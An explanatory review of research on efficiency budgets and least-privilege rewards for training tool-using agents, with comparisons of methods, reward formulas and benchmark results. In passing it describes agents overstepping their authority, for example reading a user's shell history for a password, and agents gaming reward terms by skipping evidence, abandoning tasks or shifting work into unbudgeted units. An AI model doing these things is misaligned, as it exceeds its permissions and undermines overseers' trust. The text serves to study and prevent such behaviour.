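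Another part of the reward offsets some of the slack. The agent gets up to 0.2 for the share of its calls that use a tool named in the reference solution. If it makes the four reference calls and two lookups with other tools, it stays within its budget of six, but this bonus falls from 0.20 to 0.13. The agent loses more reward this way than by going three calls over the budget with the expected tools, so the slack mostly allows for extra calls to tools that the teacher also used.

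### How much slack does an agent need?

Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained one model, Qwen3-4B, without the slack and again without the whole efficiency term. They tested it on three tool-use benchmarks:

| Training | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Budget with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Budget equal to the reference count | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
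| No efficiency term | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

Removing the slack lowered scores by a total of 9.3 points across the three benchmarks, while removing the entire term lowered them by 5.7. On this evidence, a budget that is too tight can be worse than no budget. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because the same model's BFCL score changed by 6.4 points when the researchers regenerated the training data with a different teacher, and they described that difference as noise. They also present the result as support for setting a separate target for each task, but a budget equal to the reference count is still specific to each task, so the comparison is really about slack.

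A single budget for all tasks also hurt accuracy more when it was tight than when it was loose. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to delegate parts of a problem to other models and tools, each with a cost. An attempt got the full efficiency reward up to a target cost, beyond which the reward fell, reaching zero at twice the target. Halving the target from 8 to 4 lowered accuracy by 3.14 points, while raising it to 12 or 16 raised accuracy by less than one point.

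A budget can be too tight even when it is based on an exact minimum. *DetourBench* (2026) points out that a known solution proves only that a task is possible, since a shorter one may exist. Its tasks are therefore small enough for a program to search every sequence of actions and find the fewest accesses, such as opening a record, that each task needs. The benchmark stops each agent at 1.5 times this minimum, roughly the allowance that Abdelaziz and colleagues use. Five models made 375 attempts at 25 tasks, and 99 of the attempts failed. The agent ran out of budget in 95 of those failures, and the failures ended a median of three accesses from the goal.

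Only 7.6% of the accesses in failed attempts were repeated or invalid, so very little of that budget was obviously wasted. The minimum applies to an agent that knows in advance which of several similar records is the right one, but a real agent has to open some of them to find out. An allowance of 1.5 times the minimum can therefore be a reasonable threshold for a mild penalty, but it is harsh as a hard limit.

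People also find it hard to say which extra calls are unnecessary. In *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people carried out 58 ride-hailing tasks in the role of the agent. The researchers used the median number of tool calls and the median number of messages to the user as separate allowances for each task. Other people then judged which of two successful agent attempts was more efficient. A score based on excess calls and messages agreed with these judgments 90.6% of the time when the attempts differed in the number of messages, but did no better than chance when they differed only in tool calls.

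The people also disagreed among themselves most about tool calls. Some extra calls are useful, such as checking the travel time to several pickup points before booking, but a budget based on call count treats them the same as pointless searches. This is another reason to leave slack, and to penalize calls only lightly when the main concern is overreach rather than cost.

### Shortening a successful attempt

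A known solution can contain a lot of waste, and adding slack to its length only raises the allowance further. Ye and colleagues instead have a judge model shorten a successful attempt before counting its calls. Their method, CARE-PO, sets each budget in four steps:

1. The judge reads the attempt and reduces it to a chain of essential steps, noting the evidence each step needs.
2. The length of the chain becomes the proposed budget. Any names or other items that the agent could learn only from its tools go on an evidence checklist.
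3. A separate prompt, which starts from the assumption that the budget is too low, checks the chain. Everything a step uses must come from the question or an earlier result, the steps must fit together, and the number of calls must be achievable in practice.
4. If the chain fails this check, the judge tries again with a looser budget. Ye and colleagues drop the task if the budget has to rise to the length of the original attempt.

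This resembles removing pieces from a patch, but nobody runs the shortened chain. The judge can mark a search as unnecessary because it already has the contents of the next page, while an agent new to the task might need that search. The prompt for finding budgets that are too low should catch some of these errors, but it also relies on a model's judgment.

The method also rejects most tasks. Ye and colleagues started with about 64,000 successful attempts of at least five calls. They kept only tasks with at least two checklist items, a budget at least as large as the checklist, and an original attempt at least twice as long as the budget. That left 1,825 tasks, and they trained on 300 of them with budgets of three, four or five calls. The original attempts averaged 10.5 calls.

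### A reward that falls with every call

The budget enters the reward through a cost, *u*:

reward = *V* × [1 + λ tanh(γ(1 − *u*))]
*u* = charged calls / *B* + (1 − *c*)

*V* is 1 if the agent succeeds and less than a third of *c* if it fails. The evidence coverage, *c*, is the share of the checklist that appears in the agent's tool results. An exact repeat of an earlier call counts as two charged calls. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so with λ at 0.5 the factor in brackets stays between 0.5 and 1.5, and no failure can score higher than a success.

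Suppose an agent makes six calls, finds all the evidence and answers correctly, and γ is 1. With a budget of 3, *u* is 2 and the reward is 1 + 0.5 × tanh(−1), or about 0.62. With a budget of 10, *u* is 0.6 and the reward is about 1.19. The same attempt counts as wasteful for an easy task and economical for a hard one:

| Calls, with all the evidence | Budget of 3 | Budget of 6 | Budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
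| 3 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The reward keeps rising as the number of calls falls below the budget. An agent with a budget of six gets 1.00 for using all six calls and 1.23 for using three. CARE-PO therefore encourages fewer calls at every point, not only above the budget, and the budget determines how strongly.

The evidence term is meant to stop agents from saving calls by skipping the research. Missing half of the checklist adds 0.5 to *u*, as much as spending another half of the budget. This removes most of the advantage of a lucky guess. An agent that makes no calls and guesses correctly has a *u* of 1, because it found none of the evidence, and gets a reward of 1.00. An agent that finds everything in exactly the budgeted number of calls gets the same reward, but one that finds everything in five calls on a budget of four gets only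 0.88.

Ye and colleagues also train the model to respond to an effort tag in the prompt. Training penalizes each call more under the "low" tag than under the "high" tag. The user can then choose between fewer calls and more thorough work without training another model.

### What CARE-PO achieved

Each cell shows the success rate on GAIA's 165 questions and the average number of tool calls, averaged over three runs:

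| Qwen3.5 size | Untrained | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.27 | 28.1%, 4.14 | 31.9%, 5.01 | 31.9%, 7.60 |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.26 | 40.6%, 5.01 | 39.8%, 3.42 | 43.8%, 4.44 |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.66 | 52.1%, 5.57 | 57.4%, 5.20 | 54.7%, 6.12 |

CARE-PO reduced calls in all six cases and raised the success rate in five. In the sixth, the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort, the success rate fell slightly, but the drop was well within chance. The 27-billion-parameter figure for OTC-PO comes from a checkpoint saved before that model stopped using tools.

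Most of the saving at 9 billion parameters came from ending hopeless attempts. The untrained model hit the limit of 20 calls in 15.6% of its attempts, and almost all of these ended in a wrong answer. After training, the model hit the limit in only 1.4% of attempts at low effort, which accounts for 58.5% of the saving. The trained model also made 57.5% fewer calls on the 37 questions that both versions got right every time.

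A judge model classified 58% of the calls that disappeared as repeats, 20% as adding no information and 21% as necessary. The success rate didn't fall on GAIA, perhaps because the model wasted fewer attempts on loops, but it did fall on other questions.

Ye and colleagues tested the models on four other sets of questions, most of which require combining just two facts. The 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models had no significant losses. The 9-billion-parameter model did worse than its untrained version on all four sets at both effort levels. On one set, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 70.4% at high effort and to 63.2% at low effort. At low effort, it made 23% as many calls as before training across the four sets, compared with 35% for the largest model and 48% for the smallest.

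A budget exists only during training. Once the model is in use, no formula sets the number of searches for a new question, so the model relies on the habits it has learned. These models learned their habits on tasks with many unnecessary calls to remove. The simpler questions had few, so the same restraint made the models skip calls they needed.

In the last fifth of training, the 9-billion-parameter model's successful attempts used fewer calls than the estimated minimums, averaging 2.16, 2.77 and 2.91 calls on tasks with budgets of three, four and five. The judge's budgets may have been a little high, or the model may have been skipping evidence. If the reward had stopped increasing once the number of calls fell to the budget, training would not have favored going lower.

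The experiment doesn't show how much the separate budgets contributed. They only ranged from three to five, and no comparison run used a budget of four for every task. The role of the evidence term is also unclear. Without it, the success rate at 9 billion parameters was 39.6% instead of 39.8%, and the average number of calls rose from 3.42 to 4.00. The increase came entirely from wrong answers, as correct attempts made 2.61 calls either way. The term therefore doesn't seem to have made successful research more thorough.

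### Limiting kinds of access

A budget can also be a list of what an agent may do. This would catch the agent from the first section that searched the user's shell history for a database password, even though it made only three tool calls. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, give each action a score from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority:

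- write: changing files or records
- execute: running code
- external: reaching outside the environment
- secret: reading sensitive data
- scope: affecting a wide area
- persistent: leaving changes that outlast the operation

A program scores each action before it runs, based on the command and its target, and again afterwards, based on what changed. For each kind of authority, it keeps the higher of the two scores. If the environment blocks a command, the attempt still counts.

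Each task has an "envelope", a set of six scores describing the authority that is sufficient for the task. Tu and Tu wrote the envelopes along with the tasks, using coding agents to produce most of the material under human supervision. The calculation then has two steps:

authority used = the highest score of any action, for each kind of authority
excess = max(0, authority used − envelope), for each kind of authority

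Consider a task that asks an agent to read a bug report and suggest a patch. Reading an ordinary file needs none of the six kinds of authority, so suppose the envelope is zero throughout. One agent reads the report and replies with a suggestion. Another also applies the patch and runs the tests, which the program scores at 0.4 for writing and 0.5 for executing:

| | Write | Execute | External | Secret | Scope | Persistent |
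|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent that suggests a patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent that also applies and tests it | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excess of the agent that applies it | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the request had been to fix the bug, the envelope would allow both writing and executing, and the excess would be zero. The agent gets no extra reward for staying below the envelope.

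The full reward is

0.60 × success + 0.20 × evidence + 0.10 × correct escalation − 0.20 × excess − 0.75 × blocked actions − 0.12 × forbidden reads − 0.05 × action count − 0.05 × malformed actions

"Evidence" means that the agent looked at what it needed before answering, and "escalation" means handing a decision to a person when the task calls for it. The excess term weights the six kinds of authority and adds more for secrets. If it were just their sum, the agent that applied the patch would lose 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18, while a clean attempt would score 0.80. Tasks that require only a proposal also forbid changes, so applying the patch would count as a violation too. The penalty is far larger for a blocked action than for an excess that the environment permits.

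### Ten writes can cost the same as one

The excess depends on the highest score, so repeating an action doesn't increase the excess. If a task needs one file changed and the agent changes ten, each edit might score 0.4 for writing. The highest score is still 0.4, which the envelope allows. In Qu and colleagues' cleanup scenario, deleting all five files could get the same score for writing as deleting only the two trash files.

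The "scope" score is meant to measure breadth, but it rates each action separately, so five commands that each delete one file may look narrow while one command that empties a folder looks broad. To fix this, the program would have to score the actions' combined effect, for instance by counting the changed files at the end.

Tu and Tu's reward includes two terms that help a little. One is a small penalty on the number of actions. The other adds up the excess from each step, up to a limit, so ten writes in a read-only task receive a larger penalty than one. This second term doesn't help when the task permits writing, because then no single step exceeds the envelope. Their success check helps more, because it compares the final state with the expected one and rejects extra writes. This check is practical when the task's author knows exactly what the result should be.

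An envelope and a count therefore work best together. The envelope can stop an agent from reading credentials when it only has to edit code, and the count, a budget of files or lines, can limit how much code it edits.

### What the envelopes achieved

Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others, with four or eight attempts at each. An attempt counts as a safe success if the agent completes the task with enough evidence, leaves the right final state and stays within its authority. The safe success rate rose from 64.36% before training to 98.48% after. Successful attempts in which the agent exceeded its authority fell from 132 (4.56% of all attempts) to 23 (0.79%).

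Most of the rise in safe success came from completing more tasks. Counting safe and unsafe successes together, the untrained model completed 68.9% of its attempts and the trained model 99.3%. Among completed attempts, the share with excess authority fell from 6.6% to 0.8%. This drop is large in relative terms, but it accounts for only about 4 of the 34 points by which safe success rose.

The result also comes from the best of three training runs. On a subset of 206 test tasks, the runs reached 85.98%, 97.63% and 86.29%, compared with 61.65% for the untrained model. Tu and Tu tested only the 97.63% run on all 500 tasks. The other two runs had trouble with malformed tool calls on unfamiliar services. A developer who trains once will probably get a result closer to 86% than to 98%.

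The tasks are synthetic and follow fixed patterns, and training and testing use the same environment and scoring program. Tu and Tu drew 200 of the test tasks from types that didn't appear in training, and the trained model succeeded safely in all 1,020 attempts. This shows some ability to generalize within that environment.

The training helped much less on ToolPrivBench, which tests whether agents choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one is enough. The untrained model chose the more powerful tool in 45.2% of cases, and the trained model did so in 45.0%. When the prompt explained the principle of using the least authority, the rates fell to 41.2% for the untrained model and 37.9% for the trained one. Training on another 400 tasks, half of them modeled on ToolPrivBench, lowered the rate without the explanation to 38.1%. Agents seem to learn restraint for the kinds of situation they practice,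 so a developer would need varied training tasks. Tu and Tu recommend keeping permission checks and sandboxes in place regardless of the training.

No model was trained without the excess term, so it isn't clear how much the envelopes contributed to the reduction. The success, evidence and blocked-action terms could account for part of it.

### What happens when the budget is wrong?

Suppose a question needs four calls to find two facts, with two calls for each. Three attempts all give the right answer. One makes the four calls. Another finds both facts but makes six calls. The last makes two calls, finds only one of the facts and guesses the rest. CARE-PO's reward for each depends on the budget as follows, with γ at 1:

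| Attempt | Budget of 2 | Budget of 4 | Budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 calls, both facts | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 6 calls, both facts | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.12 |
| 2 calls, one fact | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

Ye and colleagues argue that an error in the budget changes the strength of the pressure but not its direction. That is true when two attempts find the same evidence. Here the four-call attempt always scores higher than the six-call one, by 0.23 with the correct budget and by about half that with either wrong budget.

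When attempts find different amounts of evidence, the size of the budget can change which attempt scores highest. Missing a fact lowers the reward as much as using a fixed share of the budget, so each fact is worth fewer calls when the budget is smaller. With a budget of 2 calls, half the evidence is worth one call but takes two to find, so the attempt that guesses scores highest. With a budget of 8, half the evidence is worth four calls, so the complete attempt scores highest. Overestimating the budget is therefore safer here than underestimating it.

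With the formula of Abdelaziz and colleagues, an overestimate doesn't penalize necessary calls. If the reference solution contains eight calls when four are enough, the budget is 12, and the agent can make eight unnecessary calls without an efficiency penalty. If the reference solution contains only two of the four necessary calls, the budget is three, and a complete attempt loses 0.025. That loss is small, but the agent also gets full coverage for making only the two listed calls, so no part of the reward favors the complete attempt.

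An error in an envelope affects a whole kind of action. If Tu and Tu's envelope for a bug fix left out permission to run code, every agent that ran the tests would be penalized on every such task, and training would teach agents to submit untested fixes. An envelope that is too narrow also gives an agent little reason to hold back once it has exceeded the envelope, because further actions of the same kind add little to the penalty. If an envelope is too wide, only the small penalty on the action count limits how many actions of the extra kind an agent takes. This matters much more for credentials than for code edits.

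| Method | Who sets the budget, and from what | Below the budget | Budget too low | Budget too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelaziz and colleagues | A formula, from a teacher model's calls | No bonus | Mild penalty on needed calls | Some unnecessary calls go unpenalized |
| Ye and colleagues | A judge model, from a shortened successful attempt | Reward keeps rising | Skipping evidence can pay | Weaker pressure, but on every call |
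| Tu and Tu | The task's authors, from the kinds of access the task needs | No bonus | Agent learns to avoid a needed kind of action | One kind of action is nearly free |

### How sharply should the penalty start?

A trainer who has a budget must also decide how much to penalize the agent for exceeding it. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) compared eleven training rewards in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. In their experiments, the prompt includes a budget drawn at random, regardless of what the task needs, and the agent sees how much of it remains after every turn. They trained two sizes of Qwen3.5 to write code that operates simulated apps and to move through a simple grid world.

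They measured how often an agent succeeded within its budget and compared each reward with the best one at the same budget. The table gives the average gap for six of them:

| What happens beyond the budget | Average gap to the best reward |
|---|---|
| The attempt stops | 7.6 points |
| The reward is zero, even for a success | 3.3 points |
| The reward is −1, even for a success | 6.0 points |
| The reward falls in proportion to the overrun | 14.0 points |
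| The reward falls with every unit used, before and after the budget | 3.8 points |
| The reward falls by a learned step, then further with the overrun | 2.9 points |

Letting an attempt continue past the limit worked better than stopping it, even though the agent got no reward for finishing late. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the agent learns from the extra steps. When finishing late earned a reward of −1, agents kept to the budget most strictly but succeeded less often, because failing within the budget scored better than succeeding just outside it. The same incentive led agents to abandon the thirty-file migration.

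The proportional penalty did worst, although it has the same basic shape as the penalty of Abdelaziz and colleagues. Part of the reason is that an agent that runs one step over loses very little reward in training, but the evaluation counts its attempt as a failure. Such strict scoring makes sense for a real limit, such as a spending cap, but a good attempt can exceed an estimate of *N* when the estimate is wrong. A sudden drop in reward at the estimate would turn small errors in it into large penalties, so a gradual penalty is still the better choice for going over it.

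The experiments also show that agents can shift activity into a unit the budget doesn't limit. When the budget limited the number of steps, trained agents made more app calls in each step. With a budget of 10 steps, some made about 1.9 calls per step, compared with around 1.0 for agents whose reward ignored the budget. The prompt encouraged combining calls, which is often sensible.

### Setting a budget without a known solution

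None of the call budgets works for a task that nobody has solved. Abdelaziz and colleagues need the teacher's calls, and Ye and colleagues need a successful attempt to shorten. They leave tasks without one to future work. Having people do each task first, as Han and colleagues did, provides both a solution and a count, but this is expensive for thousands of tasks, especially long ones.

Forecasting token use from the task description takes less compute, but it isn't accurate. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Experts had already estimated how long each task would take a developer. These estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the number of tokens the agents used. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

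The models' own forecasts were no better. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the project and estimate how many tokens it would use. The correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and every model's estimates were too low. Two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many.

More recently, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) found in *TokenCast* that the problem remains. They asked models for a range that should contain the actual token use 90% of the time, but the ranges given before the task started contained it only 52.7% of the time. A predictor trained on past runs reached 82.0%. Its estimates improved considerably once the agent had started, but those later estimates come too late to set a budget in advance.

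Even a perfect forecast of what the agent will use would include its waste, so it would estimate *F* rather than *N*. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive runs of a task contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. A budget based on such runs would permit that repetition.

Kinds of access seem easier to set in advance. A person who has never fixed a particular bug can still say that the fix shouldn't require payment records or access to the user's email. Details, such as which folders a build script writes to, are harder. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduces a test of whether models can do this, with 120 terminal tasks and human-reviewed permission labels. According to Tu and Tu's summary, leading models withheld access that tasks needed and granted access that they didn't. So a model can draft an envelope, but someone should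 check it, preferably by completing the task within it. A task may also have several valid answers. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds that about 30% of tasks on Microsoft's Graph service have more than one minimal set of permissions.

The lack of a known solution matters less in group-relative training, because the trainer doesn't need a budget until the agent first succeeds. While every attempt at a task fails, a footprint penalty would only teach the model to fail with fewer actions, so the trainer can leave it off. Once an attempt succeeds, the trainer can check and shorten that solution and use it to set a budget with some slack, which stays fixed for the rest of training.

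## What if a task has more than one smallest solution?

A budget taken from one successful attempt reflects that attempt's approach, and a different approach may be just as minimal. Suppose a program misreads dates that include a time zone. One developer edits two source files to fix it. Another edits one source file and adds a package that handles time zones. Undoing any part of either fix brings the bug back, so neither can be made smaller. The two fixes also can't be ranked by size, because the first edits more files and the second adds a package.

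Sizes like these form a partial order, which means that some pairs can't be ranked. A fix that edited both files and also added the package would be larger than either developer's fix, but the two-file fix and the package fix can't be ranked against each other. A set of solutions in which no two can be ranked is called an antichain. A task's minimal solutions always form an antichain, and the task has a single smallest solution only when that antichain has one member.

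In the time-zone example, *N* has no value until somebody decides how many file edits a package is worth. The package fix is smaller if a package counts for less than one file, and the two-file fix is smaller if it counts for more. This differs from a tie, where two fixes have the same size and both meet *N*. Removing pieces doesn't settle which fix is smaller, because it shrinks each solution separately, and with substitute tools the result depended on which tool was removed first.

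Nobody seems to have measured how often code-editing tasks have more than one smallest solution, although the audit by Zhu and colleagues found valid alternative fixes. A count of such cases does exist for permissions.

### Counting minimal sets of permissions

Xin Xu of Carnegie Mellon University made the count for *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, using tables that Microsoft and Google publish for developers. Microsoft's table links 919 permissions to the operations each one allows in Graph, the service through which programs reach data such as Teams messages and user accounts. Google's table covers 23,852 operations in 517 services and lists the permissions that allow each operation. Any one permission on an operation's list is enough, and 46% of the operations with a list have more than one.

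Xu calls a set of permissions a grant, and calls one grant smaller than another if it allows only part of what the other allows. A grant is sufficient for a task if it allows every operation the task needs. A sufficient grant is minimal if no smaller grant is sufficient.

To find the minimal grants, a program takes the list of permissions for each operation in the task and finds every set that includes at least one permission from each list and has none to spare. It then discards any set that allows everything another set allows and more. Suppose a task needs operations 1 and 2, and three permissions are available:

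- P allows operations 1, 2 and 3.
- Q allows operation 1.
- R allows operations 2 and 4.

P alone is sufficient, and so are Q and R together. P also allows operation 3, and Q and R together also allow operation 4, so both grants are minimal and neither is smaller than the other. If R allowed only operation 2, Q and R together would be the single smallest grant.

The tasks came from the tables too. For Graph, Xu grouped operations by the first two parts of their web address and kept groups of 2 to 12. For Google, each task was all the operations on one type of resource, if there were 2 to 25. A separate set of Google tasks combined two, three or five randomly chosen operations.

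| Tasks | Number | Share with no single smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, acting for a user at work | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, acting as an application | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, acting for a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, one type of resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random operations | 25,020 | 3.4–4.0% |

Xu attributes the lower Google rate to narrower permissions. The problem therefore depends heavily on how a vendor divides up its permissions, and a vendor can remove many cases by adding an intermediate permission. A third collection of services had no cases in 1,500 tasks, mostly because its specifications record how a program logs in rather than what it may do.

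These rates don't measure how often a working agent would face the choice. An agent's real tasks might mostly use a few operations with one obvious permission, or mostly operations without one. The 147 Graph tasks in the first row that lack a single smallest grant also share only 51 distinct antichains, so a few overlapping permissions account for many of them.

### The unit decides which grant is smaller

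One of the Google tasks is to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Two grants are minimal:

| What the grant allows | "bigquery" | "cloud-platform.read-only" | Smaller grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 286 | 565 | "bigquery" |
| Services | 10 | 27 | "bigquery" |
| Operations that change something | 144 | 61 | "cloud-platform.read-only" |

A company worried about leaks would probably choose "bigquery", and one worried about damaged data would choose the read-only permission. Oddly, the read-only permission allows 61 changes. Xu infers changes mainly from the type of web request, so some of the 61 may be harmless. That would strengthen the case for the read-only permission for a company worried about damage.

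Xu compared pairs of minimal grants on these three measures and on whether a grant reaches any administrative functions. At least two measures ranked the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of the 150 Google pairs. The rate was 23.4% of 565 pairs for Graph at work and 15.7% of 363 for Graph as an application. It was zero for personal accounts, but there were only 13 pairs.

For the other 71% of Google pairs, one grant is at least as small as the other on all four measures. A trainer who is content with these counts could treat that grant as the smaller one, which would resolve most of the cases that a strict comparison of permissions leaves open.

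Minimal grants for the same task can differ greatly in how much they allow. For editing a message in a Teams channel, one allows 6 operations and another allows 265. An agent could choose either and still get a perfect score for choosing a minimal grant.

### What six models chose

Xu then asked six frontier models from different companies to choose a grant. When every option was minimal and the models were shown only the permissions' names, they chose the grant allowing the fewest operations 54.6% of the time and the one allowing the most 20.6% of the time. All six agreed on 39.8% of the 98 antichains. When the models were also shown how many operations each grant allowed, they chose the narrowest grant 79.9% of the time.

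In a harder version, the options for 285 Graph tasks also included grants that were larger than necessary. The models were told to choose the grant that gave the least additional authority. Across 1,708 decisions, they chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time, but the narrowest grant only 74.1% of the time. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as small as the chosen grant on all four measures and smaller on at least one.

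Most of those choices were poor, but a penalty on non-minimal grants would apply to almost none of them. The models were picking from a list, though, and an agent that writes its own permission request could also ask for too little or for something that doesn't exist.

### How benchmarks arrive at one answer

Benchmarks that test whether agents take too much authority need a definition of the right amount. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a level from 0, for observing, to 4, for bulk or administrative actions. The right set of tools is the one whose most powerful tool has the lowest level. If several sets share that level, the right one has the fewest tools. The researchers wrote the requests and arranged the tools so that each request would have only one right set.

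Two of the researchers then checked 200 of the answers and initially agreed on 193. Most of the disagreements were about whether the true minimum was one broad tool or several narrow ones, and Xu's tables often have no answer to that kind of question.

FORTIS counts a set of tools as over-privileged if it contains any tool outside the reference set, even a weaker one. In its online-shopping tasks, the ten models matched the reference set exactly in at most 2.2% of cases. Li and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the tools. Overlapping tools are also the most likely to allow reasonable alternatives to the reference set, so some of the mismatches may be such alternatives.

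ToolPrivBench (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026, *When Lower Privileges Suffice*) avoids the problem by using only cases with two groups of tools that clearly differ in privilege. The agent gets three tools with lower privileges and three with higher ones, and each can do the task alone. Two models and then human reviewers checked every case, and the reviewers discarded those in which the difference in privilege was unclear. Any of the three lower-privilege tools is a correct choice, so the benchmark doesn't need a single best tool.

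AuthBench, the benchmark in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tests whether models can identify which files an agent should be able to read, write or execute. According to Xu, it compares these three kinds of access separately but picks the policy with the smallest total size. The paper acknowledges that the answer may not be unique, because different agents can take different routes. *OverAct* (2026) likewise defines the minimum as the fewest tools that satisfy the request. Taken literally, this definition makes one tool that can open a whole mailbox a smaller solution than two that can each open one folder.

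These choices make sense for a benchmark, because its designers can leave out unclear cases and still learn whether agents use an administrator's tool when an ordinary one would do. A reward based on such a clear contrast can also work in training. Yang, Bu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on good examples, then trained it with a reward that was highest when it succeeded with the weaker tools. The share of cases in which the model used a stronger tool too early fell from 64.9% to 27.0%.

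A trainer who doesn't handpick tasks can't discard every unclear case, and a penalty trains the agent to prefer whichever solution happens to be the reference. Suppose all eight attempts at the time-zone bug succeed, four with each fix, and the trainer's only reference is the two-file fix. With a penalty of 0.05 per surplus file or package, the package fixes get a reward of 0.95 and the two-file fixes get 1. If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1 for the package fixes and +1 for the two-file fixes, exactly as if the package fixes had failed. If the reference had been the package fix, training would have favored that fix just as strongly.

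### Measuring excess from the nearest reference

A trainer can keep several references and compare each attempt with whichever gives it the smallest excess:

excess = the smallest value, over all references *R*, of
max(0, files changed − files in *R*) + max(0, packages added − packages in *R*)

The table applies this and two other remedies to four fixes that all pass the tests:

| Fix | Excess over the two-file fix alone | Excess over the nearer of both references | Does another fix match or beat it on both counts? | Excess if a package counts as three files |
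|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two files | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| One file and a package | 1 | 0 | No | 2 |
| Two files and a package | 1 | 1 | Yes | 3 |
| Three files | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 |

The lean package fix gets the same penalty as the two padded fixes when there is only one reference. Adding the second reference leaves only the padded fixes with any excess.

The trainer has to compare the attempt with one reference at a time. Merging the two references into an allowance of two files and one package would let an agent do both fixes without penalty. Authority envelopes also have to be kept separate. If a task can be done with either of two sets of permissions, neither of which contains the other, it needs two envelopes, because a single envelope covering both would let the agent use all the permissions together.

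Adding a reference can lower an attempt's excess but never raise it. If a reference is padded, the same padding no longer counts as excess in any attempt, so each reference needs pruning and checking before it joins the set.

A missing reference causes the opposite problem. Researchers in grammar correction have studied this because they often score a program by comparing its corrections with a few written by people. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, estimated that people would correct a sentence of up to 15 words in about 1,350 different ways on average. Raters accepted even the rarest corrections 78% of the time. With 20 references, a perfect corrector would match one of them only about half the time, and each further reference would add less than half a percentage point.

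Too few references also reward a program for leaving mistakes alone. Suppose a program is 90% sure that a phrase is wrong, has a 60% chance of finding a valid correction, and the references cover 15% of valid corrections. If it corrects the phrase, its chance of matching a reference is 0.60 × 0.15 = 9%. If it changes nothing, its chance is 10%, the probability that the phrase was already right. Choshen and Abend found that real systems made far fewer changes than people did.

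An excess penalty should need fewer references than this, because it compares counts rather than text and because an agent that leaves the bug in place fails the success check and earns no reward. The penalty would still be biased toward approaches that someone thought to include. No one appears to have trained an agent on its excess over the nearest of several references, so the case for doing so rests on reasoning alone.

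### Keeping the costs separate

The trainer can also count packages and files separately, and penalize an attempt only if another properly checked solution is at least as small on both counts and smaller on one. In the table, this gives the same verdicts as using both references, but nobody has to decide how many files a package should count as.

The drawback is that an attempt can avoid a penalty by being smallest on one count, even if it is much larger on others. For example, a fix that edits no source files but adds five packages would go unpenalized, because no other fix edits so few files. Each added count gives attempts another way to avoid the penalty. With Xu's four measures, most pairs still had a winner, but with twenty, few might.

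Tu and Tu kept their six kinds of authority separate until the final reward, but they used only one envelope per task, so their experiment doesn't test what happens when a task has several minimal solutions. No one seems to have tried training with a penalty only for attempts that another solution beats on every count.

### Letting a stated preference decide

A team can also decide how much a new package counts relative to an edited file. If it counts a package as three edited files, the two-file fix has a size of 2 and the package fix has a size of 4, so *N* is 2. If it prefers maintained packages to its own code and counts a package as half a file, the package fix is smaller, at 1.5.

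This always produces a ranking, but it penalizes a valid fix for being the wrong kind. In the table's last column, the lean package fix has a larger excess than the padded three-file fix. That is reasonable if the team wants to avoid packages, but a mistake if the trainer made up the exchange rate. A gentler rule would use the preference only to choose between solutions that are already minimal, and would penalize the less preferred kind less than padding.

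The agent also needs to know the preference. If training always counts a package as three files and the prompt doesn't include this rule, the agent will probably avoid packages even for users who prefer them. A trainer could vary the preference from task to task and state it in the prompt, much as Ye and colleagues did with their effort tag.

There is some evidence that agents respond to stated privilege costs without being trained to. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran eight models on ToolPrivBench and added a privilege cost from 1 to 10 to each tool's description. This cut the early use of stronger tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not. Combining the costs with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best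 case, the share of tasks completed without a stronger tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

Those tasks all have a clear line between weaker and stronger tools. Xu's experiment is closer to this problem, because the models were choosing between minimal grants when the operation counts led them to favor the narrowest. Even then, only three of the six models chose the narrowest grant at least 95.9% of the time. The other three chose it 53.1% to 76.5% of the time. Training might make models respond to the counts more consistently, but neither study tried it.

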